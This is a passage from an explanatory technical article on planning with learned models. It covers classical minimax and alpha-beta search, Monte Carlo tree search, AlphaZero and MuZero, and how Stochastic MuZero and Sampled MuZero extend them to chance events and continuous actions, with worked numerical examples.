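# Extending learned-model search to random, continuous and hidden-information domains

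## How classical engines, AlphaZero and MuZero search, and what they take for granted

Learned-model search is a family of AI methods in which a program plans ahead using a model of its environment that it has learned from experience. Chess programs have planned ahead for decades using a simulator, a program that applies the true rules exactly and returns the next state. A learned model replaces the simulator with neural networks trained to predict the results of actions. The best-known example is MuZero, from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, although its search was not given the rules.

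MuZero's design still relied on conditions that hold in chess but not in many other domains. Each action had only one possible outcome, the program could list every available action, no player held private information, and the program could practice as much as it needed. Researchers have since relaxed these conditions one by one. Stochastic MuZero handles chance, Sampled MuZero handles action sets too large to list, EfficientZero learns from far less play, and Student of Games (first released as Player of Games) handles hidden information. All four build on search ideas that date back to the earliest chess programs.

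### Game trees and minimax

Chess, Go and shogi can each be represented as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another, until the game ends. A program that could follow every line to its end would never make a mistake, but there are too many positions to do this. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible states and shogi about 10⁷¹. Engines therefore look only some distance ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are.

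The estimate comes from an evaluation function, which takes a position and returns a number. A procedure called minimax then carries these numbers back up the tree, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's possible replies lead to positions worth +0.3 and +0.8 to White. After the second, they lead to positions worth −0.5 and +2.0. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so the first move is worth +0.3 and the second −0.5, and White should play the first.

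The example also shows how engines save work. Once the program finds the reply worth −0.5, it can skip Black's other replies to the second move, because Black already has an answer that makes this move worse than the first. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the minimax result. It saves the most work when the engine examines good moves early, so developers put a lot of effort into how engines order moves.

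Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched in this way, and so does Stockfish, an open-source engine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the Stockfish version that won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2016. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum of handcrafted features of a position, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. This sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so a small extra search first played out pending captures and checks. The engine also used rules of thumb from chess to skip lines that were merely unlikely to matter. One of these assumes that passing the turn would be worse than making a move, which is usually true in chess but false in some endgames. An opening book covered the start of the game, and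 a precomputed table gave the best move in every position with six pieces or fewer and in some with seven.

The Stockfish team removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, and a neural network now evaluates positions. According to the release notes, the developers trained the network for version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, which they rescored with a network from Leela, another chess engine. Stockfish still uses a fast search under exact rules, and its team says version 18 can examine over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. "Classical" here refers to that kind of search, whatever evaluates the positions at the end of it.

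### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) runs many search simulations and spends more of them on promising moves, so its tree grows unevenly. Each simulation is one pass down the tree from the current position to a new leaf and back. Older versions evaluated a leaf by playing random moves from there to the end of the game, which gave the method its name. In AlphaZero and its successors, a neural network evaluates the leaf instead.

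For every move *a* at every position in the search tree, the program stores three numbers. N(a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move. Q(a) is the average value those simulations found, where value means the expected total future reward (in chess, the expected result of the game). P(a) is the policy prior, the probability the network gave the move before any search.

A search simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program computes a score for each move, follows the move with the highest score, and repeats this until it steps off the edge of the existing tree. The usual scoring rule has the name PUCT. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *OptionZero*, write it with a single constant c:

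score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N(a))

The Q term favors moves that have done well so far. The other term favors moves that the network rated highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N(a) grows. The constant c sets the balance between them.

Suppose four search simulations have passed through a position with two legal moves, three through the first and one through the second. The average values are 0.50 and 0.45, the priors are 0.4 and 0.6, and c is 1. The square root of the four visits is 2. The first move scores 0.50 + 0.4 × 2 / 4 = 0.70, and the second scores 0.45 + 0.6 × 2 / 2 = 1.05. The program therefore searches the second move next, even though its average so far is lower, because its prior is higher and it has been tried only once.

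The next step, expansion, begins when the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds the position as a new node and calls the network once. The network returns a value for the position and a prior for each available move, and those moves start with zero visits.

During backup, the program adds one visit to every move along the path and updates each move's average value. The new Q is (N · Q + G) / (N + 1), where N is the move's visit count before the update and G is the value that came back. In a two-player game, the program counts the value from the point of view of whoever was to move, since a good leaf for White is a bad one for Black. Suppose the new leaf in the example comes back at only 0.05. The second move now has two visits and an average of 0.25. With five visits in total, its score falls to about 0.70, while the first move's score has risen to about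 0.72, so the next simulation goes back to the first move.

After a fixed number of simulations, the program stops searching and uses the visit counts at the root to choose a move. In serious play it makes the most-visited move. In MuZero's version of PUCT, c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. It reaches only about 1.29 over the 800 simulations of a typical board-game search, so a constant is a good approximation.

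MCTS averages evaluations where minimax takes the best or worst case. Silver and colleagues noted that earlier chess programs using MCTS were much weaker than those using alpha-beta. They argued that MCTS works well with a neural network because the network makes occasional odd errors in its evaluations. Averaging over a large part of the tree tends to cancel these errors out, whereas minimax passes the largest one up to the root. This is a plausible explanation of AlphaZero's success, but they did not test it separately.

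### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaced the handcrafted evaluation with one neural network. The network takes a board position *s* and returns a list of move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, the expected result of the game. Its weights start out random, and the program learns without human games.

AlphaZero plays against itself. At every move it runs an MCTS of 800 search simulations and turns the visit counts at the root into a probability distribution π over the moves. During training it usually draws its move from π, and it adds some random noise to the priors at the root, so that it keeps trying different things. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

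l = (z − v)² − π · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the distribution the search produced. The last term penalizes large weights (its c is unrelated to the c in PUCT).

The method works because of the middle part. Suppose the network gives two moves priors of 0.4 and 0.6, and after 800 simulations the search has visited them 200 and 600 times. Looking ahead has shifted the probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75, and training pushes the network to output those probabilities without searching. The next search then starts from better priors and values, so it can look further into the lines that matter, and its result is again a little better than the network's output.

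In the preprint's training runs, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, using 5,000 of Google's specialized chips. It passed Stockfish's level in chess after four hours. The peer-reviewed version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018), reports a longer match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. That version of Stockfish was the 2016 champion and used a handcrafted evaluation, so we can infer little from the score about how AlphaZero would do against Stockfish today.

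### How MuZero replaces the rules

For all its generality, AlphaZero used the rules of the game inside its search. Schrittwieser and colleagues point to three places where it did so. The simulator supplied the next position after each move, it supplied the list of legal moves at each node, and it marked the nodes where the game was over and scored them. MuZero does all of this with a learned model, which consists of three functions:

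- The representation function h turns the observations so far into a latent state, a vector of numbers in which the model represents the situation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Atari the observations are the last 32 screen images and the actions that went with them.
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
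- The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

(The MuZero literature often says "hidden state" for latent state. The word has nothing to do with hidden information in games such as poker.)

MuZero's search is almost the same as AlphaZero's. MuZero calls h once to turn the current situation into the root of the tree, then works only with latent states. To add a leaf it calls g and then f, once each, so a simulation takes about as much computation as one of AlphaZero's. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root, where it has access to the real game. Deeper in the tree the search can try illegal moves, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in the games it trains on. The search can also run past the end of a game. Training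 treats a finished game as a state that stays the same forever, so the network should keep predicting the same value there. Because Atari scores have no fixed upper limit, MuZero rescales the Q values to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the current tree, before it applies PUCT.

Training starts from stored games. The program picks a moment t in one of them, applies h to the observations up to that point, and then applies g five times in a row, feeding in the five actions that really came next. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets. For the reward, the target is the reward the game actually paid out. For the policy, it is the distribution π that MCTS produced at that moment of the game. For the value in board games, it is the final result. Atari games are long, so there the value target looks only ten steps ahead:

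zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

The u's are the rewards that followed, γ = 0.997 is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less, and ν is the value that the search estimated ten steps later. The total loss adds up the errors in all three predictions over all the steps, and the program adjusts h, g and f together to reduce it. Board games give no rewards along the way, so for them the loss has no reward term.

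*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) explains that MuZero's dynamics function learns solely from predicting rewards, values and policies. This loss does not compare a latent state with the true next position or require the model to reconstruct the screen, so the latent state needs to carry only what helps with those three predictions. That can still be a lot of information. For chess, the DeepMind team had to give the model the last 100 board positions, where AlphaZero had used 8, so that it could predict draws correctly.

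MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 2,000% on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human testers' score, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of them. But on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human testers averaged 4,753 points, MuZero scored zero.

Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search contributes to MuZero's performance by testing restricted versions of it on eight tasks, including Ms. Pacman, a small version of Go and simulated robot control. They scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and full MuZero was 100%. A version that used its model to look only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. A version that searched deeply only to produce its training targets reached 68.5%, and one that searched deeply only to choose its moves during training reached 66.7%. They concluded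 that planning helps most during learning, by giving the network better targets and producing better games to learn from.

### What the later systems drop

Determinism is the easiest of these assumptions to see in the mathematics. In chess, a position and a move fix the next position. MuZero's dynamics function also returns one next latent state for each action, so its search tree cannot represent chance events. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions for future work. The standard Atari simulator is deterministic too, so they varied the start of each test game, for example with up to 30 idle actions. In the supplement to the journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, they also tested Ms. Pacman with a setting that ignores the chosen action a quarter of the time and repeats the previous one.

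AlphaZero and MuZero need a small, listable set of actions because their networks have one output for each possible move. AlphaZero's network has 4,672 outputs for chess, 11,259 for shogi and 362 for Go, though only a fraction of these moves are legal in any one position. Atari has 18 actions. When MCTS expands a node, it gives each move a prior and a visit count. A robot arm that can turn by any angle has infinitely many actions, so a network can't have one output for each.

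Under perfect information, every player sees the whole position, so the root of the search tree is the actual state of the game. MuZero relaxes this assumption slightly because it works from observations, which can be incomplete. Hamrick and colleagues point out that a few frames of an Atari game do not show, for example, when the ghosts in Ms. Pacman will turn dangerous again. But no opponent in these games has private information. Schrittwieser and colleagues state in a footnote that their method does not directly address games such as poker.

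Cheap simulation covers three different things, and a system can do without one while still needing the others:

- A simulator inside the search. AlphaZero needs exact rules to move through its tree. MuZero does not.
- Many search simulations per move. Both programs use 800 in board games, and MuZero uses 50 in Atari. This requirement is softer than it looks. On Ms. Pacman, MuZero learned an effective policy with only 6 per move, fewer than the number of actions, although it did better with more.
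- Many environment steps in training, where an environment step is one real interaction with the game, as opposed to a search simulation. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames for each Atari game. At the normal speed of 108,000 frames per half hour, that is more than ten years of continuous play. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, re-ran the search on old games with the newest network to get fresh training targets, and it made do with 200 million frames, or about 39 days.

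EfficientZero goes after the number of environment steps.

### What none of the four extensions drops

All of these programs rely on a reward that people defined in advance. In board games, the rules determine the score of the final position, and in Atari, the reward is the points earned in the game. MuZero learns to predict the reward, but it is trained to match the points actually earned.

The action types are fixed as well. The legal moves change from one chess position to the next, but the ways in which pieces can move do not, and an Atari player has the same 18 actions throughout. A program can learn that some actions are useless, but it cannot add new ones. OptionZero, by Huang and colleagues, still uses only the original actions, but it learns useful sequences of up to six of them and treats each sequence as a single step in the search. With sequences of up to three actions, this raised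 the mean score on 26 Atari games from 923% to 1,054% of the human level.

Finally, AlphaZero and MuZero assume that play comes in episodes that end and restart. AlphaZero needs games to end because its value target is the game's final result. MuZero's ten-step targets remove that need in Atari, but it still trains on a very large number of separate games. AlphaZero's overlong chess and shogi games count as draws, and Atari evaluation games stop after 30 minutes. Only what the program has learned carries over from one game to the next.

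## Stochastic MuZero and planning when a move can have several outcomes

After a backgammon player moves, the opponent rolls two dice, which can show 21 different rolls, so each move has 21 possible outcomes. MuZero's model has to represent all 21 with a single next latent state. We might expect this to make its predictions vague. Less obviously, it can also make the model systematically overrate risky plans, and this error grows as the player who supplies the training data gets better.

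### Why a deterministic model misjudges chance

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with an example about bears in a forest, adapted here to use a box. A closed box holds either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal odds. A player who leaves it shut gets a reward of 0.6. A player who opens it sees the bear and can then hug it or walk away. The reward is +1 for hugging a teddy, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly, and 0 for walking away.

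After opening the box, the player does best by hugging teddies and walking away from grizzlies. This gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. Leaving the box shut gives 0.6, so the player should not open it.

Suppose that a MuZero-style model trains on the records of a sensible player who sometimes opens the box anyway, hugs every teddy and never hugs a grizzly. Training starts from the closed box and feeds in the actions that came next. In these records, "open, hug" always ends with +1 and "open, walk away" always ends with 0, and the model learns both values correctly. The planner then picks the better of the two continuations and assigns opening the box a value of 1. It opens the box, and even if it then plays perfectly, it earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.6.

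More data of the same kind would not help, because the model already matches the records. The trouble is that the player's decision to hug depended on the bear, and the model's input contains only the actions. The bear is what statisticians call a confounder, a factor outside the model that influences both the action and the result. Writing π(hug | bear) for how often the recorded player hugged each kind of bear, the model learns this value:

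V(open, hug) = [0.5 · π(hug | teddy) · 1 + 0.5 · π(hug | grizzly) · (−0.5)] / [0.5 · π(hug | teddy) + 0.5 · π(hug | grizzly)]

If the player hugs everything, the formula gives 0.25, which is the true average reward for hugging whatever is in the box. If the player hugs every teddy and a tenth of the grizzlies, it gives 0.86. The planner will wrongly open the box if the player hugs every teddy but fewer than about 36% of the grizzlies. Rezende and colleagues calculated the model's estimates for 500 randomly generated policies and also found that the model overestimated the reward more when the recorded policy was better. This is a problem for MuZero, which trains on the games of a player that keeps improving.

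The figure of 0.25 is also wrong for planning, because it assumes the player commits to hugging before looking in the box. If leaving the box shut were worth 0.4, a planner that relied on 0.25 would leave it shut, although opening it is worth 0.5. A correct planner has to separate chance outcomes from the player's moves and let the player's next move depend on the chance outcome.

MuZero handles chance better than this argument suggests, and Rezende and colleagues examined its search trees to find out why. The model correctly values "open" alone at 0.5, because it has not yet fixed the action that follows. The first search simulation that tries opening the box therefore returns the right value. Later simulations go on to "open, hug" and return 1, which gradually pulls the average away from 0.5, so a short search can get the right answer where a longer one gets it wrong. The policy prior also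 helps when grizzlies are more common than teddies, because hugging is then the less likely action and the search tries it less.

These protections are only partial. Rezende and colleagues also ran expectimax, a search that takes the best value at the player's choices and the average value at chance events. With the deterministic model, it consistently chose the risky path in the bear problem. In MiniPacman, a small Pac-Man game with randomly moving ghosts, planning with the deterministic model earned visibly less reward than planning with the corrected one, under both expectimax and MCTS.

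The correction gives the model the action the player intended before any random exploration changed it. The model learns to predict this intention as though it were a chance outcome. After the box opens, the intention is "hug" half the time and "walk away" half the time, and it reveals which bear is inside. The planner can then choose the best action for each bear and arrive at 0.5. In MiniPacman, MCTS with the corrected model found a much better policy than the one that had produced the training data. But the intention is only as informative as the player's understanding of the situation, so if the player acts at random, it carries no information about the bear.

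### Codes for what the environment did

Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, handled chance by learning codes for what the environment did. They used a discrete autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses its input into one of a limited number of codes and the other rebuilds the input from that code. In the box example, one code would come to mean "teddy" and another "grizzly". A modified MCTS then searches over the player's own actions and these codes.

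One of their tests was chess, which has no randomness of its own. They treated the opponent as part of the environment, so the program chose only its own moves and the opponent's replies were modeled as random events. Their planner clearly outperformed a version of MuZero that learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded games. They also applied the method to DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment in which the program works from large images and sees only part of its surroundings.

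Treating an opponent as chance can change which move the search chooses. In the minimax example from the previous section, Black's replies to White's first move are worth +0.3 and +0.8 to White, and the replies to the second move are worth −0.5 and +2.0. Minimax chooses the first move. If the model predicts that Black replies at random, the averages are 0.55 and 0.75, so the search chooses the second move, even though a competent opponent will choose the reply worth −0.5. If the model has learned from strong players that Black finds the better reply nine times in ten, the averages become 0.35 and −0.25, and the search chooses the first move again. The choice of move therefore depends heavily on who played the recorded games.

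### Afterstates and chance nodes

Antonoglou and colleagues (2022) brought these ideas into MuZero in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, calling the result Stochastic MuZero. Antonoglou had also worked on both earlier papers. Julian Schrittwieser, lead author of the MuZero paper and co-author of this one, described the method in a 2022 blog post with the same title.

Stochastic MuZero splits every transition into two parts. The player's action leads to an afterstate, the situation after the player has acted but before chance has. Chance then selects an outcome, which together with the afterstate determines the next state. In backgammon, the afterstate is the board after one player has moved and before the other has rolled. In 2048, a puzzle on a 4×4 grid, the player slides all the tiles in one direction and equal tiles merge into one tile of twice the value. The game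 then adds a 2 (with probability 0.9) or a 4 (with probability 0.1) to a random empty cell. The afterstate is the grid after the slide and before the new tile appears. In the bear example, it is the opened box before anyone has looked inside.

The model needs five functions, where MuZero had three. The news site Synced sets them out in *DeepMind & UCL's Stochastic MuZero Achieves SOTA Results in Complex Stochastic Environments* (2022). The representation and prediction functions do the same jobs as in MuZero, and the other three handle the two-part transition:

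- The afterstate dynamics function φ takes a latent state and an action and returns a latent afterstate.
- The afterstate prediction function ψ takes an afterstate and returns a value Q and a list of probabilities σ, one for each possible chance outcome.
- The dynamics function g takes an afterstate and a chance outcome and returns the next latent state and a reward.

The search tree now alternates between two kinds of node, starting with a decision node at the root. Decision nodes represent states, and their branches are actions. Chance nodes represent afterstates, and their branches are outcomes. At a decision node, the program picks the action with the highest PUCT score, as MuZero does. At a chance node, it draws an outcome at random according to σ. If it used PUCT there too, it would favor lucky rolls and plan as though it could rely on them.

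Suppose the search in the box example tries "open". The function φ produces the afterstate, and ψ returns a value of 0.5 and outcome probabilities of 0.5 each. The search adds a chance node to the tree and sends 0.5 back to the root. The next simulation through "open" reaches the chance node and draws an outcome, say the teddy. The function g produces the latent state for an open box with a teddy in it, and the prediction function returns a value close to 1 and a high prior for hugging. Another simulation draws the grizzly and gets a value close to 0 and a high prior for walking away. About half of the draws are teddies, so the average for "open" stays near 0.5 however long the search runs, and the planner correctly leaves the box shut.

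### How the model learns which outcomes exist

The stored games contain observations without labels showing which part was chance. A backgammon programmer could label every roll by hand, but Stochastic MuZero is meant to work without these labels. During training, another network, the encoder, reads the observation that follows the chance event and assigns an outcome to that step. The search cannot use the encoder because the future observation does not exist yet, so it relies on the probabilities σ.

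The possible outcomes form a fixed list, the codebook. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), an outline of the algorithm under DeepMind's copyright, gives the codebook 32 entries in all experiments. Each entry, or code, is a one-hot vector of 32 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The encoder outputs 32 numbers, cᵉ, and the program replaces them with the nearest code, c. The squared distance from cᵉ to the i-th code is ‖cᵉ‖² − 2cᵉᵢ + 1, so the nearest code has its 1 in the position where cᵉ is largest. According to the notes to *Stochastic muzero*, an independent reimplementation, the encoder also gets random noise during training.

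This is a variant of the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). The standard version learns its codes and trains a second network to rebuild the input from them. Stochastic MuZero keeps the codes fixed, and its pseudocode has no network that rebuilds observations. The codes have no meaning at first and acquire one because they help with MuZero's usual predictions. If teddies and grizzlies shared a code, the model could not predict the reward for hugging, so training pushes the encoder to give them separate codes.

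Training runs the model forward through stored games for K steps at a time, as in MuZero. At each step the program feeds the real action into φ and the encoder's code into g. It adds up MuZero's errors in reward, policy and value, and then adds a chance loss, which Schrittwieser's post writes as follows:

L_chance = Σ l_Q(zₜ₊ₖ, Qᵏ) + Σ l_σ(cₜ₊ₖ₊₁, σᵏ) + β · Σ ‖cₜ₊ₖ₊₁ − cᵉₜ₊ₖ₊₁‖²

Each sum runs over steps k from 0 to K − 1. The l_Q term measures how far the afterstate's predicted value is from the value target z. Because of this term, a chance node has a usable value as soon as the search reaches it.

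The l_σ term trains the outcome probabilities to match the codes that the encoder assigned. A standard choice for this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that σ gave to the code that occurred. In the box example, with half teddies and half grizzlies, predicting 0.5 for each gives an average loss of 0.69, while predicting 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.20, so training moves the model toward the true odds. The average loss never reaches zero because the bear is random.

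The last term, the commitment cost, pulls the encoder's raw output toward the one-hot vector that replaces it, so that the replacement changes the output as little as possible. The constant β sets this term's weight relative to the others.

The codes remove the confounding only if they capture everything that influenced the player's choice, which is one of two conditions that Rezende and colleagues give. They considered models that group observations into a small number of clusters and warned that a cluster number may leave out something relevant. The same caution applies to a codebook with 32 entries. It is large enough for backgammon's 21 rolls and for 2048, which has at most 30 outcomes because a new tile can appear in at most 15 cells with one of two values. In a setting with hundreds of relevant outcomes, several would have to share a code.

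The other condition is that the training data include every action under every outcome, at least occasionally. If nobody in the data ever hugs a grizzly, the model's prediction for "grizzly, hug" is a guess. The policy prior for that action should be close to zero, so the search rarely explores it. MuZero also adds noise at the root, so it sometimes tries unpromising moves in its own games.

### What chance nodes cost in search depth

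In the pseudocode, each search simulation adds one node to the tree and calls the networks for that node, much as in MuZero. But a full turn takes two nodes, one for the action and one for the outcome, and the outcomes multiply the number of branches.

The pseudocode sets 100 simulations per move for 2048. In a deterministic game with four possible moves, that is enough to visit every position up to three moves ahead, since 4 + 16 + 64 = 84. In 2048 with six empty cells after the slide, each afterstate has 12 possible outcomes. Looking one full turn ahead therefore takes 4 afterstates and 48 states, and the next slide would add 192 more afterstates. MCTS does not fill its tree this evenly, but the comparison shows how quickly random outcomes use up the simulations.

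For backgammon, the pseudocode sets 1,600 simulations, twice as many as MuZero uses in its board games. If half of them go to the best move, each roll of two different numbers (probability 1/18) gets about 44 simulations, and each double (probability 1/36) gets about 22. Those simulations must cover the opponent's replies to the roll and everything that happens afterward. The pseudocode also has settings for Leduc poker, a tiny poker game in which the program treats the cards it cannot see as chance. A comment there gives the large number of chance outcomes as the reason for using 1,600 simulations.

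A shallower tree relies more on the network's value estimates. When Rezende and colleagues added chance nodes to a search with the uncorrected deterministic model, the results improved somewhat, even though that model ignored the outcomes, because the extra branches kept the search near the root, where the model's values were correct. For a model that handles chance properly, a shallower tree is only a disadvantage.

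### Results in Go, 2048 and backgammon

Antonoglou and colleagues report that Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the state of the art in 2048 and backgammon and played Go as well as standard MuZero. Go has no chance, so that result shows that modelling chance did not weaken play where it wasn't needed. Schrittwieser's post also reports that the model's distribution over chance outcomes collapsed to a single outcome in Go, while in backgammon it spread over exactly 21, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, without the model being given that number. A single outcome makes sense in Go because the opponent's reply is an action in the tree, which leaves nothing for a chance code to represent.

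The backgammon opponent was GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong setting of the free program GNU Backgammon. It searches three moves deep under the exact rules. With about 20 legal moves per turn and 21 rolls between turns, it searches 20 × 21 × 20 × 21 × 20, or about 3.5 million positions, in line with Schrittwieser's figure of several million. According to his post, Stochastic MuZero played better with a much smaller search, and it improved with more simulations. If it used the 1,600 simulations given in the pseudocode, it looked at roughly one position for every 2,200 of GNUbg's. The ratio of total computation is different, because the two programs use different amounts of computation to evaluate a position. The pseudocode covers only single games without the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes, so the result does not extend to full match play.

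Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero in 2048. This is the clearest evidence that the chance nodes matter, since the two programs are otherwise so similar. Synced reports that Stochastic MuZero also matched or beat AlphaZero, as well as earlier methods that had a perfect simulator of the random events. Learning the odds instead of being given them seems to have hurt performance little or not at all in this game.

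Stochastic MuZero compares less favorably with the best 2048 programs. Schrittwieser's post describes it as outperforming earlier agents, which had relied on knowledge of the simulator. Guei (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, calls its score of about 510,000 points comparable to those of other high-performance learning methods. Guei's own specialized program averaged 625,377 points, about 23% more, and built a 32,768 tile in 72% of its games. It uses large lookup tables of tile patterns instead of a deep network, and its expectimax search applies the game's exact rules.

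Guei also found that results in 2048 improved significantly when training started with deliberately optimistic values, which push the program to try moves it would otherwise ignore. Researchers had supposed that the randomness of such a game gives a learning program all the variety it needs, but randomness varies the positions the program sees without making it test different moves.

### Later work

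Guei also combined Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel MuZero, which changes how the search picks and tests actions so that a few simulations are enough to improve the policy. This is useful because chance nodes use up simulations quickly. Guei reports that the combination significantly reduced the computation needed to train deep networks for 2048.

*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a program of this type, Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, to measure how hard different versions of a game are. In Tetris Block Puzzle, the player places blocks on an 8×8 grid to complete lines, choosing among several blocks on hand. A random new block replaces each one used. With three blocks on hand, as in the standard rules, the program averaged 6,544 points, close to the 6,750-point limit that Wang and colleagues set to stop games from running forever. Training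 took 500 iterations on a machine with four consumer graphics cards from 2017, so the method no longer requires a large laboratory.

The variants show how much the amount of chance matters. The average score fell to 4,126 with two blocks on hand and to 39 with one. Letting the player see upcoming blocks raised the score, but by less than an extra block on hand did. Adding new block shapes, which increases the number of possible random outcomes, lowered it. With two blocks on hand, no preview and two added shapes, the program did not settle at the maximum score in any run.

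Wang and colleagues conclude from the score of 39 that the game with a single block is too difficult. They may be right, since a player with one block can't rotate it and can only choose where to put it. But they did not compare the program with another strong player or with the best achievable score, so the low score could also come from a weakness in the planner. The smaller differences between variants are uncertain for the same reason, because a shape that makes the game harder for a person might not make it harder for this search.

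There is less evidence for Stochastic MuZero outside games. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as relevant to wireless networks, where users move and data traffic varies at random. Such an application would test the method in a way that 2048 and backgammon cannot, because network users' behavior can change after training ends, while the odds of a tile or a dice roll stay the same.

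## Sampled MuZero and planning when the actions cannot all be listed

Stochastic MuZero adds chance to the search tree, but it still picks its moves from a short list, four in 2048 and about 20 in a typical backgammon position. The actions of robots and vehicles cannot all be listed. A steering wheel can turn to any angle, and a simulated human body has dozens of joints that all move at once. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) extended MuZero to these problems with a program called Sampled MuZero. At each node, it draws a small number of actions at random, usually from its own policy, and searches only those. Surprisingly few actions are enough, provided the search accounts for how it drew them.

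### Why tree search needs the whole list

MuZero's network has one output per action, and its search computes every action's PUCT score to find the highest. Neither is possible with infinitely many actions.

Cutting each joint's range into a few steps makes the actions possible to list, but their number grows exponentially with the number of joints, as Yang, Wei and Duvaud (2020) point out in *Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model*. With seven steps per joint, one joint has 7 actions and two joints have 49. A simulated humanoid with 21 controls has 7²¹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁷. One with 56 controls has about 2 × 10⁴⁷, roughly as many actions at every instant as chess has states. Even with two steps per joint, 21 joints give over two million actions, and MuZero used only 50 search simulations per move in Atari. Cutting up the range also discards its structure, because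 a plain list of actions doesn't record that turning by 10 degrees is closer to turning by 20 degrees than to turning by 170.

The network can avoid listing every action by treating each joint separately and outputting seven probabilities for each, 147 in total for 21 joints. Multiplying one probability per joint gives the probability of a complete action. Hubert and colleagues use this design in most of their control experiments. However, it can't represent that two joints should move together. If the good choices are to swing both arms left or both arms right, a network that gives each arm even odds will put half its probability on swinging them in opposite directions. The search also still has to compare complete actions, and there are as many of those as before.

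### Two earlier continuous versions

Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *A0C*, adapted AlphaZero to continuous actions with an older technique called progressive widening. Each node starts with a very short list of actions, and the list grows as the search returns to the node:

m(s) = c · n(s)^κ

Here m(s) is the maximum number of actions allowed at the node, n(s) is the number of visits to it, and c and κ are constants, with κ between 0 and 1. When the node has fewer than m(s) actions, the program draws a new one from the policy network and adds it. Otherwise it picks one of the actions already there. Promising nodes get more visits and therefore more actions.

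For a continuous quantity, a network gives a probability density, which measures how concentrated the probability is around a point. A probability can't exceed 1, but a density can be arbitrarily large, and a very large one would outweigh the Q term in PUCT. Moerland and colleagues therefore let the network influence the search only through the actions it proposed. They also found that the policy could collapse during training, with its samples getting closer together until the calculation failed, so they added a term to the loss that rewards a spread-out policy. They tested A0C on one task, swinging up a pendulum, with ten repetitions, and it learned the task. Given equal computing time, it did best with 10 simulations per move, since larger trees left time for fewer training episodes.

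Yang and colleagues did the same for MuZero, with a learned model in place of the simulator. They put the density back into PUCT by dividing each action's density by the total over the node's list. With their settings, 50 simulations gave seven actions at the root, with about seven simulations each. On two simulated pendulum-balancing tasks, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds, the program reached the best possible score after about 4,000 steps on one and 9,000 on the other. It learned faster than soft actor-critic, a strong method that does not plan with a model.

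These tasks are much smaller than controlling a 21-joint body, and Hubert and colleagues note that neither program had been shown to work well on tasks with many controls. Yang and colleagues' use of the density also has a flaw, which Sampled MuZero's correction removes.

### Drawing actions and correcting the priors

Sampled MuZero keeps MuZero's networks and changes what happens when the search adds a node. The program draws K actions from a proposal distribution β. For each one it stores the prior π(a), the proposal probability β(a), and the fraction of the K draws that landed on it, β̂(a). It then replaces the prior in PUCT with a corrected one:

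π̂(a) ∝ (β̂(a) / β(a)) · π(a)

The ratio β̂/β is how often the program drew an action divided by how often it would draw that action on average. An action it never drew has a corrected prior of zero and is not in the tree. The rest of MuZero stays the same, including training the policy network to match the visit counts at the root.

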